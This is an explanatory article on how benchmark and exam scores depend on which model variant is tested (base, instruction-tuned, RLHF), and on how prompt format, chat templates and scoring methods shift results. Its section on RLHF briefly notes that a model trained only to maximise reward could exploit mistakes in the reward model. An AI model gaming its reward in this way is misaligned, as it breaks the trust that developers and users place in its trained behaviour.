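# How evaluation results depend on which model variant is tested: base, fine-tuned or RLHF-trained

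## The variants of a model that can be tested

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers build one in stages. The first, pretraining, produces a base model, which can only continue whatever text it receives. Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. A model's variants are versions that share the same pretraining but differ in later training. Companies, researchers and governments test models with exams, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks and a rule for scoring them) and trials of dangerous abilities. The same test can give different results on different variants. In OpenAI's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 before and after post-training, exam scores barely changed, but the model's confidence became a much worse guide to whether it was right.

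When asked "What is the capital of France?", a chat model replies that it is Paris. A base model may do something else, because the text it learned from contains that question in many settings. Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of lecture slides, lists four completions a model might produce: the word "Paris", a full sentence naming Paris, a row of lettered options from Paris to Rome, and a string of further questions about the capitals of England, Belgium and Italy. The last would be marked wrong in an exam, although it is a good continuation of the text. Patel (2025) points out in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that training data may contain lists of questions, so a pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions. The same kind of model will complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", so it has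 the knowledge but may not give it when the prompt is a question.

Real exam prompts include more instructions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) show one from a medical exam set in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. It contains a question about antibodies, four lettered options and a closing request for a single letter. For Llama models, they add a system message (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that repeats the request. The closing request may also help a base model, since a letter is likely to follow it, but the system message relies on training that a base model has not had.

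### What each stage of training changes

In pretraining the model reads an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that each actual next token (a word or part of a word) becomes more probable. For a passage of $T$ tokens, Patel writes the quantity to minimise as

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is everything before it, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that token in that place. Nothing in the sum rewards truth or usefulness as such. A base model therefore reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, misinformation and abuse included, as Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, notes.

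Instruction tuning keeps the same formula but trains the model on requests paired with good answers. The model's outputs start to look like answers, in that they address the request, keep to the format and stop when they are done. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, used roughly 13,000 such pairs by Barolo's count. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

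This stage also fixes a chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's in the training text. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, just as the base model did. The markers make a reply the likely continuation. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, both built on the Mistral-7B base, use different markers, and using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If the evaluator leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may carry on writing the user's message. For the Llama 3 base model, PyTorch's documentation recommends a separate prompt format because that model was not trained on the chat markers.

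Instruction tuning shows the model good answers but does not teach it which of two passable answers people prefer. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then writes answers of its own and shifts towards those that score well. In symbols, the training looks for the model $\pi$ that achieves

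$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the model's answer to it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting point, often the instruction-tuned model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model has moved from that copy. It is the logarithm of an answer's probability under the new model minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference, averaged over answers the new model writes. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving, so a larger $\beta$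 keeps the model closer to its starting point, even where moving further would raise the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty exists because the reward model makes mistakes, which a model trained only to maximise the score might exploit.

The formula has a consequence that matters for testing. If the model could represent any distribution of answers, the exact optimum would be

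$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In this ideal case, RLHF reweights answers that the reference model could already give. With $\beta$ at 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 7. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but the calculation shows how a modest preference among annotators can become near-certainty in the model's outputs.

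Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. With either method, the visible change is mostly in how the model writes. Lambert reports that the preference stage of Tülu 3 made the model substantially chattier while also improving some skills. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, says preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly".

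RL with verifiable rewards trains a model to give correct answers. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains that the objective keeps the same form, but the reward is now 1 if an automatic check passes and 0 if it fails. For example, the check passes if the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 developed long written reasoning, reflection and checks of its own work through large-scale training of this kind. An evaluator who allows only a few words of output will cut such a model off before it reaches an answer. The method also depends on earlier training because, as *What Broke & Why* observes, reinforcement learning can only amplify good behaviour that already appears in the model's own attempts.

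Refusal training often has no separate stage. Patel describes the simplest method, which is to add harmful requests to the instruction-tuning data with refusals as the answers. Preference training can serve the same purpose. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, ends with an RLHF stage for safety and tone, partly because no earlier stage checks final answers for harmful or incoherent content. Its developers first used a public prompt collection without filtering, which weakened other abilities, most visibly coding, so they trained on the 75,815 prompts that passed a filter.

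The order given here is the textbook one, but practice varies a good deal. *Rufus-Air* puts RLHF last, after training on search tasks. Developers who work on reasoning and agents often leave out preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why*. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" models, which the developers made by running reinforcement learning from two different instruction-tuned starting points. Several developers in 2026 trained a set of specialist models and then distilled them into one final model. By Lambert's account, there were nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. "The RLHF version" is therefore a vague description of a current model unless the developer also lists the training stages.

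### Variants, snapshots and configurations

"Snapshot" and "configuration" are easy to confuse with "variant". A snapshot is the model's weights saved at one point in training, so one training run yields many snapshots. A configuration is one set of weights served with a particular set of safeguards, tools and settings. Safeguards are anything meant to prevent harmful output, from refusal training to separate filters that inspect requests and replies.

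A helpful-only model is a variant that developers train to comply with all requests, so that testers can measure its abilities without refusals interfering. Developers reserve it for testing and research. This training can also have side effects.

The deployed model is the final snapshot with the system prompt and safeguards that users encounter. Tests on it measure what the public can get it to do, which may be less than the weights are capable of.

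Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses all of these distinctions. The two products have the same weights. Fable has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, follow the same arrangement. The difference in safeguards also affects scores on ordinary tests. In a personal blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributes it to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks with no cyber content.

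Even a careful document can be unclear about which safeguards a variant has. Anthropic's summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", but its section on evaluations says the same configuration has none. Yet Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and Anthropic used a separate helpful-only variant for a test on influence campaigns. Most likely, "no safeguards" means that there are no filters around the model, while the refusals trained into its weights remain.

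### What a score describes

An evaluation score applies to a particular combination of weights, prompt format, number of attempts, grader and safeguards. Changing just one of these can change the score.

The prompt alone can change a model's result. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) includes an experiment in which a tuned model, prompted in the plain format suited to its base model, gave a different average result from the one the same weights gave through the chat template. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* describes the template as an option that the person running the test switches on. The number of attempts also matters, since a model that solves a problem one time in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. The result can also depend on the grader. A program that searches the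 output for "Paris" would accept the earlier completion that listed Paris, London, Berlin and Rome, but a human examiner would mark it wrong.

A low score can therefore have several causes. The model may lack the ability, or the test may have failed to bring out an ability the model has. The second case is a failure of elicitation. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools or training to get a model to show its full ability. The model's training may also have led it to refuse, or a filter outside the model may have blocked its reply.

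When a base model does poorly on a test, the prompt is often suspected of failing to elicit an ability the model has. The standard remedy is few-shot testing, in which the prompt includes worked examples for the model to imitate; a zero-shot prompt has none. The sampling experiments used few-shot prompts to distinguish a base model that cannot follow the instruction from one that cannot do the task. With a single worked example, the base model came within 0.10 of the target distribution on three of five tasks and within 0.20 on all five, where 0 is a perfect match. The instruction-tuned model came within 0.10 on all five. Most of the ability therefore predated instruction tuning, and a zero-shot test could easily have missed it.

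Adding examples to a prompt can make a base model's outputs usable, but the examples can also influence the results, and more for one variant than another. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares how people and models describe abstract concepts. Under the original prompt, which had one example, more than half of the base models' outputs were unusable. A prompt with three examples fixed that, and the base models then matched human answers better than their instruction-tuned counterparts did. But when the researchers chose the two added examples to stress one kind of description, the base models' outputs shifted towards it by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for the tuned models.

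Unwillingness is easier to spot when the model refuses openly, and the tester can then repeat the task on a helpful-only model. Missing ability is the hardest of the three to establish because the tester has to rule out every other explanation. A poor result from one zero-shot prompt is weak evidence of it, but the evidence becomes much stronger if the result stays poor after the tester has tried worked examples, several attempts, suitable tools and a variant that does not refuse.

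### Which variants outsiders can obtain

Not every tester can run those checks. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often publish the base model alongside the post-trained one. Barolo gives Olmo 3 as an example. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) could compare such pairs for Mistral 7B, two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B. The exception in its sample was Phi-4, whose base version Microsoft withheld over safety concerns.

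Closed developers usually offer only the deployed model. Most exceptions are old. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), for example, includes tests of davinci-002, an OpenAI base model that predates the company's current line by years. Selected outsiders can get more access than the public. Anthropic writes that it engages external evaluators to test iterations of a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Everyone else is limited to the final model, and Xiao and colleagues designed their method for this limit because they expected to face it in many practical cases. Independent before-and-after comparisons therefore come mostly from open-weight models, often small ones. For the strongest closed models, the public depends on the comparisons that developers choose to publish.

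## Exam and benchmark scores before and after post-training

Early comparisons found that RLHF models scored lower on public benchmarks than their base models, a drop that became known as the "alignment tax". Later results are more mixed. Large models often keep roughly the same multiple-choice scores after post-training, while their mathematics and programming scores can rise substantially.

### The alignment tax

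OpenAI made its InstructGPT models from GPT-3 by instruction tuning followed by RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the RLHF models scored below GPT-3 on several public benchmarks. These included SQuAD and DROP, where models answer questions about a passage of text, often using counting or arithmetic in DROP's case. The RLHF models also scored lower on HellaSwag, where they choose the most plausible continuation of a short text, and on French-to-English translation. Even the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored lower, and the losses were greater when the prompt contained worked examples.

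"Alignment tax" here means the ability a model loses on some tasks when developers train it to do what people want. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a large loss would give people a reason to use models without that training.

Paid raters still preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full-size GPT-3. The benchmarks covered only a small part of what customers wanted. Raters classed about 57% of customers' prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering.

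OpenAI's remedy was to keep some pretraining going during RLHF. The training objective became

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big].$$

The first part is the ordinary RLHF objective, with a reward and a penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model. The second part rewards the model for predicting passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training text, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. OpenAI used a $\gamma$ of 27.8 and eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote in training. This reduced the drop in scores on all the affected benchmarks and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

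Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value, but DROP and SQuAD scores never fully recovered and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that training computes the penalty only on answers to customers' prompts, which cover a much narrower range of material than the pretraining text, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely use.

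*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) found that modest alignment measures did not harm large models' performance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then applied full RLHF to models of many sizes and averaged their accuracy over seven question-answering and text-completion tests. The small models became a lot less accurate. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples and stayed level when it included some. TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, was the only test on which the large models did not improve.

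That pattern suggests that RLHF mainly helped the large models identify what a question required, which worked examples can also do. The programming results are consistent with this. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models that had already received extra training on Python code, using human feedback that contained almost no programming. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and modestly raised the large models' scores. However, putting a couple of code examples in the base model's prompt worked slightly better than RLHF.

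Bai and colleagues note that the effect of size may be partly an artefact, because the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and so resembled the large models' writing more than the small models'. They also warn that extrapolating from research on small models alone could be misleading.

Model size cannot explain why OpenAI and Anthropic got different results, because OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model also scored lower after post-training. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference. Of the four tests on which OpenAI's scores fell, Anthropic used only HellaSwag. The other three require the model to write an answer or a translation, which a program compares with a reference text. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, although TriviaQA also requires a written answer. The training differed too, since OpenAI included an instruction-tuning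 stage before RLHF and Anthropic did not.

Instruction tuning alone can lower benchmark scores. In OpenAI's tests, it reduced the smallest model's zero-shot accuracy on HellaSwag from 54.9% to 52.8%. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised training on human-alignment data caused a severe drop in scores on tests outside the training material, such as GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). A modified form of the training reduced the drop.

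The measured tax therefore depends on which model the RLHF model is compared with. OpenAI compared InstructGPT with the base model. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) instead compares the RLHF model with the instruction-tuned model it came from, so its figures leave out anything lost during instruction tuning. Its experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, partly because its small size makes it cheap to train. If the tax generally shrinks as models get larger, as Anthropic found, a model of that size would show a larger tax than the models people actually use.

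### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT for law schools, American school and university entrance tests, and three levels of sommelier exam. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

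Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average score did. The table shows four of the larger changes. The AP (Advanced Placement) exams test university-level material taught in American high schools, and the AMC 12 is a school mathematics competition.

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
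| AMC 12 | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% | −4 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |

The exams have so few questions that these differences are weak evidence that RLHF improved GPT-4's chemistry or damaged its economics. The 13-point fall in AP Microeconomics is a difference of four questions. On the AMC 12, which offers five options per question, the base model scored 20%, as expected from guessing, and the RLHF model got three more questions right.

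The statistics in the next four paragraphs are a new calculation from the percentages and question counts in OpenAI's tables, not figures that OpenAI published. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. The typical change, measured as the square root of the average squared change, was about 6.6 percentage points. To see how much of that could be chance, treat the two runs as independent. For an exam with $n$ questions, on which the two variants answer fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ correctly, the standard error of the difference is

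$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

On AP Microeconomics, chance alone would produce a typical change of 9.5 points, so a 13-point fall is unremarkable. Across all 28 exams, the typical change from chance would be about 7.9 points, more than the 6.6 observed. The true figure should be lower, because both variants answered the same questions and a question hard for one is usually hard for the other. Even so, the table is weak evidence of a gain or loss on any particular subject.

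A real change is more likely on the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a set of 1,080 practice questions for doctors, where the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, or by 34 questions. That is about 1.75 standard errors if the runs are independent, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The fall would pass the threshold if fewer than about 300 questions were answered correctly by one variant and incorrectly by the other. OpenAI did not publish the individual answers, so outsiders cannot check this. One result near the threshold among 28 exams is also not very surprising.

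OpenAI gave every exam equal weight in the average, so the 25 questions of the AMC 12 counted as much as the 1,080 medical ones. Across all 3,338 questions, the RLHF model got seven fewer right than the base model, so weighting each question equally turns the average gain of 0.3 points into a loss of about 0.2. Without the medical questions, the same weighting gives a gain of 1.2 points.

The equal averages rule out a large general loss. With OpenAI's weighting, the standard error of the average difference is about 1.5 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2.6 points to a gain of about 3.2. The averages do not show that the two variants have the same knowledge, since two models can both score 74% while missing different questions. The test conditions were also favourable for a base model, because OpenAI's prompts contained worked examples with explanations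 and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter.

OpenAI's other tables give a rough idea of how much one variant's score varies between runs. The RLHF column in the comparison appears to come from a run without images, because its 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, matches GPT-4's text-only score and not the 82.5% it reached with images. In the run with images, the RLHF model scored 90.0% on AP Microeconomics, the same as the base model, so the apparent loss disappeared. Images may explain that difference, but not the one in AP English Literature, whose multiple-choice part has no images. The RLHF model got 38 of its 55 questions right in one run and 40 in the other. The gain in AP Chemistry looks steadier because the RLHF model scored 71.7% in both runs.

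The comparison also leaves out the exams' free-response questions. OpenAI considered it difficult to compare the variants fairly on these, because its prompts probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Post-training would probably matter most for essays and worked solutions, so the equal averages come from the part of the exams least likely to show a difference.

Many of the exam results that OpenAI publicised for GPT-4 combine two snapshots of the model. OpenAI ran the multiple-choice questions on a snapshot from March 1, 2023, and the free-response questions on an unfinished one from February 23. An AP grade that combines both parts therefore does not measure any single version of the model. For the semifinal of the USA Biolympiad, OpenAI used a snapshot from December 16, 2022. It defended mixing snapshots partly by citing its finding that RLHF did not significantly affect the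 model's capability, but that finding covers only multiple-choice questions.

OpenAI ran the seven academic benchmarks in the same report, including MMLU, HellaSwag, DROP and HumanEval, on the base model, according to an appendix. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU is thus a score for a model that the public could not use, while its simulated bar exam result, around the top 10% of test takers, belongs to the RLHF model, so the two should not be read as results for one system. The base model's 92.0% on GSM8K comes with a further caveat, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data.

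### Base and tuned pairs among open models

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* makes the same kind of comparison with open-weight models. It tests them on US population statistics, such as how the rate of diabetes varies with age and income. In one format, the researchers ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability the model gives to each answer's letter. If the letter for "yes" gets 0.01 and the letter for "no" gets 0.03, the model's estimate is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so a base model is at less of a disadvantage than in an ordinary conversation.

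Across 94 tasks that each involve two to five personal characteristics, the instruction-tuned model matched or outperformed its base model in all five pairs. Tuning raised the scores on a number of individual tasks from zero and, less often, lowered the score on a task, including some in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 pairs. The researchers conclude that tuning does not change performance substantially.

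All the models did poorly, which limits what the comparison can show. The score is

$$S=100\times\max\left(1-\frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\,0\right),$$

where $D_{\text{model}}$ is the distance between the model's estimates and the survey data, and $D_{\text{baseline}}$ is the distance for a guess that uses almost no knowledge. A model whose error is twice the baseline's gets zero, and so does one whose error equals it. Instruction tuning could therefore halve a model's error without changing its score. The best models averaged only 17 out of 100 on these tasks in the lettered format and 33 when asked for a probability directly, so many scores were close to the range where real differences vanish.

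In the same study, the researchers also tried to teach two tuned models the missing statistics. They generated 2,500 short life stories whose characters matched a national survey of drug use, and trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on them. When the researchers asked the models directly for probabilities, Llama improved on six of ten simple tasks and Mistral on three. Neither improved on any of the 33 harder ones. A second set of stories, based on a health survey, also gave no consistent improvement. This modest amount of post-training did not make up for what the models had failed to learn in pretraining.

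### Scores stage by stage

To show which stage of training changed a score, a comparison must include the model after each stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports separate scores after instruction tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning for the Allen Institute for AI's models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It covers both the "Think" models, which reason at length before answering, and the "Instruct" models, which answer directly. The release also includes the data, code and intermediate snapshots. The paper reports gains at each stage for the Think models. Longer reinforcement learning improved the 32-billion-parameter Think model further and produced Olmo 3.1 Think.

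Ettinger and colleagues report that preference training extended the Think models' reasoning beyond what instruction tuning alone achieved and prepared the models for reinforcement learning. They designed their preference data for this purpose, so the result may not hold for preference training that aims only to please raters.

The release also shows that the term "base model" can now cover more kinds of training than it did for GPT-3. Before any post-training, Olmo 3 goes through midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. These tokens include instructions and written-out reasoning, to prepare the model for later stages. Such a base model has already been trained on some of what instruction tuning teaches, so it may do well on tests that an older base model would fail. The gap between its scores and the tuned model's then understates what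 all the training on instructions and reasoning contributed.

Midtraining can also distort a comparison if its data contain questions from a benchmark, because later reinforcement learning may appear to teach a skill when it only brings out answers the model has seen. Ettinger and colleagues suggest such contamination as an explanation for research in which training with spurious rewards worked as well as training with correct ones. They also cite a case in which correcting the prompt template helped more than reinforcement learning did. To address these problems, they made Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, on problems they had checked against the earlier training data.

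Few developers make it possible to compare a model's scores before and after post-training. Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest models in the Olmo 3 comparison, has no public base version, so outsiders cannot measure what its post-training changed.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

The Olmo 3 results include two other models that can be compared directly because they share the same pretraining with each other. One is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. DeepSeek made the other by training the Qwen 2.5 32B base model on reasoning generated by its larger R1 model. Ettinger and colleagues ran both models on the same tests, and the table gives eight of the results.

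| Test | Subject | Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | DeepSeek's R1 version |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 24.1 | 69.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| MMLU | 57 academic subjects | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| PopQA | factual recall | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 36.7 | 23.8 |
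| AlpacaEval 2 | quality of chat answers | 81.9 | 26.2 |

These differences are much larger than those in the GPT-4 comparison. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but by the same rough method as above, a gain of 43 points is about four standard errors. Leaked questions cannot explain it, because both models came out before the competition. The comparison shows how far post-training can move scores when the pretraining is the same, but it does not isolate one training method, because the two companies used different data throughout post-training.

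Scores on mathematics and logic puzzles rise most, probably because the R1 version writes out many steps before it answers. The model uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one, so it can break up a problem that it could not solve in a single step. In the GPT-4 comparison, both variants wrote a short explanation before answering, and OpenAI's RLHF aimed mainly at answers that people liked. Neither variant had much of an advantage in reasoning.

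Extra steps are less useful when the answer is a fact that the model either learned in pretraining or did not. PopQA scores barely differ between the two Qwen models, and all ten models in the Olmo 3 comparison score between 27% and 37%. On AIME 2025, the same ten range from almost zero to 79%. OLMo 2 Instruct, an older model, has the highest PopQA score but got less than 1% on AIME 2025. MMLU lies between the two tests because some of its questions need calculation and many need only recall. When post-training does raise scores on factual questions, it may do so by changing which answers the model prefers, as with GPT-4's gains on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

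Scores fall on abilities that the later training did not cover. DeepSeek's training material consisted largely of worked solutions, and the resulting model is worse at following detailed instructions and far worse on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two answers to an everyday request is better. Nearly the reverse happened with InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred even as its benchmark scores fell. OpenAI reduced InstructGPT's losses by mixing the neglected material back into training, and Olmo 3's reinforcement learning likewise included general chat and instruction following. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 78.1% on AIME 2025 and still reached 68.1% on IFBench and 69.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

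## How prompts and grading favour one variant over another

Knowledge shows up differently in the outputs of base and chat models, so a prompt or grading method that suits one of them can change the gap between their scores by tens of points, or reverse it.

### Answer letters and written answers

Testers score multiple-choice questions in two main ways. One is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters as the next token and count the most probable letter as its answer, as in the tests on US population statistics. The other is to have the model write a reply and look for the chosen option in the text.

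These methods can disagree about the same question. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a chat model is asked for the least common multiple of 4 and 10, with the options 14, 20, 40 and 60. Its reply opens with "Sure!" and chooses C, 40. The right answer is B, so anyone reading the reply would mark it wrong. The letter method uses only the probabilities for the first token, and the most probable token was "Sure", which isn't an option. If the model gave 95% to "Sure", 2% to B and 1% to C (invented figures), the letter method would pick B and mark the model right.

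Letter scoring made sense for base models. Wang and colleagues explain that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for testers to interpret their written replies. But a base model is likely to produce a letter after a list of options and the word "Answer:", and that letter's probability is easy to read. A chat model has learned to open with a pleasantry or a restatement of the question, so its first token may reveal little about its choice.

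In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the methods disagree by asking six tuned models to answer the MMLU questions with a single letter. The table shows five of those models, plus Gemma from *Look at the Text*.

| Tuned model | Answers on which the methods disagree | Score from letters | Score from text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
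| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:" and gave the letter afterwards, so when only the first token was graded, it scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A tester who compared Gemma with its base model this way could have concluded that instruction tuning had severely damaged the model.

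The disagreement was small for models that reliably began with a letter when asked to, and all of these models are old. The letter method has a different problem with current reasoning models, because it doesn't let them write out the steps that improve their answers.

Letter scores can also depend more on the order of the options than scores from written answers do. Wang, Hu and colleagues shuffled the options repeatedly and measured the entropy of the answers, which is 0 bits if the model always makes the same choice and 2 bits if it chooses evenly among four options. For Llama 2 7B, the entropy was 1.04 bits with letters and 0.68 with text. For Mistral 7B, it was 0.52 with both. A weakness of scoring written answers is that a refusal counts as wrong. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, while the letter method still gave an answer to each.

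Testers still use both methods, sometimes in the same comparison. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open-weight models by the probabilities of the options and closed models by their written answers, because testers cannot see the probabilities for closed models. Differences between the two groups therefore partly reflect the scoring method. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses written answers for every model. A separate language model, instructed not to solve the question itself, extracts the chosen option. The results include the share of replies that contain one clear choice. If that share is low, the score reflects formatting as well as knowledge.

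The wording of the question matters too. In a "cloze" test, the model sees the question but not the options, and the tester compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. For an answer $a_i$ made up of tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2, \ldots$, the score after a prompt $x$ is

$$\ell_i=\sum_{j}\log P\big(a_i^{j}\mid x,\,a_i^{1},\ldots,a_i^{j-1}\big).$$

Every extra token lowers this sum, so long answers are at a disadvantage unless the tester corrects for length, for example by dividing by the number of characters. A cloze test suits a weak base model because the model does not need to understand that a letter stands for an answer.

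Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared such choices on 26 small base models and 80 tasks in four languages. They looked for test setups in which scores rose during training, were well above chance and ranked the models consistently. Cloze tests did better for models with 2 billion parameters, while lettered options became more competitive for models with 7 billion or more.

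Qian and colleagues also found that two reasonable setups ranked six Norwegian models almost in reverse, placing 12 of the 15 pairs of models in opposite orders (Kendall's τ = −0.6). One setup used cloze questions and the other used lettered options, but they differed in four other ways, including how they combined scores across tasks, so the question format may not be the main cause.

### Worked examples and chat templates

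Qian and colleagues got consistently more informative results when they used five worked examples and several differently worded prompts. But examples can also distort answers, particularly when the tester looks only at the answer letters. In one experiment on opinion surveys, Wang, Ma and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a dummy question with the answer "C" to illustrate the format. C was then the most probable letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt asked for a letter without an example. The model's written answers were spread more evenly.

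Chat templates can have even larger effects on a base model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, on the 500 competition problems of Math-500. The model scored 69.0% when the prompt contained only the question and 61.6% with four worked examples. It scored 50.6% with the chat template of Qwen's own mathematics models and 0.0% with a template from DeepSeek's R1 project.

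Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data included questions joined directly to their answers, which would make an answer the natural continuation of a bare question. The Llama and DeepSeek base models in their experiments, however, answered more often with the R1 template than without it. The best prompt for one base model can therefore work poorly for another. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that the template also significantly affected the scores of Qwen2.5-32B, a general base model. A badly chosen prompt lowers the baseline and makes later training appear to add more than it does. This problem recurs in research on reinforcement learning.

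Using the chat template can lower a tuned model's score if the rest of the test does not suit the template, even though the model trained on it. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) examined whether adding unrelated documents to a prompt helps models answer questions. With no added documents, the template raised Llama 3's accuracy from 14.6% to 67.5%. With fourteen, it lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 35.2%. The documents therefore appeared to help when the template was absent and to hurt when it was used.

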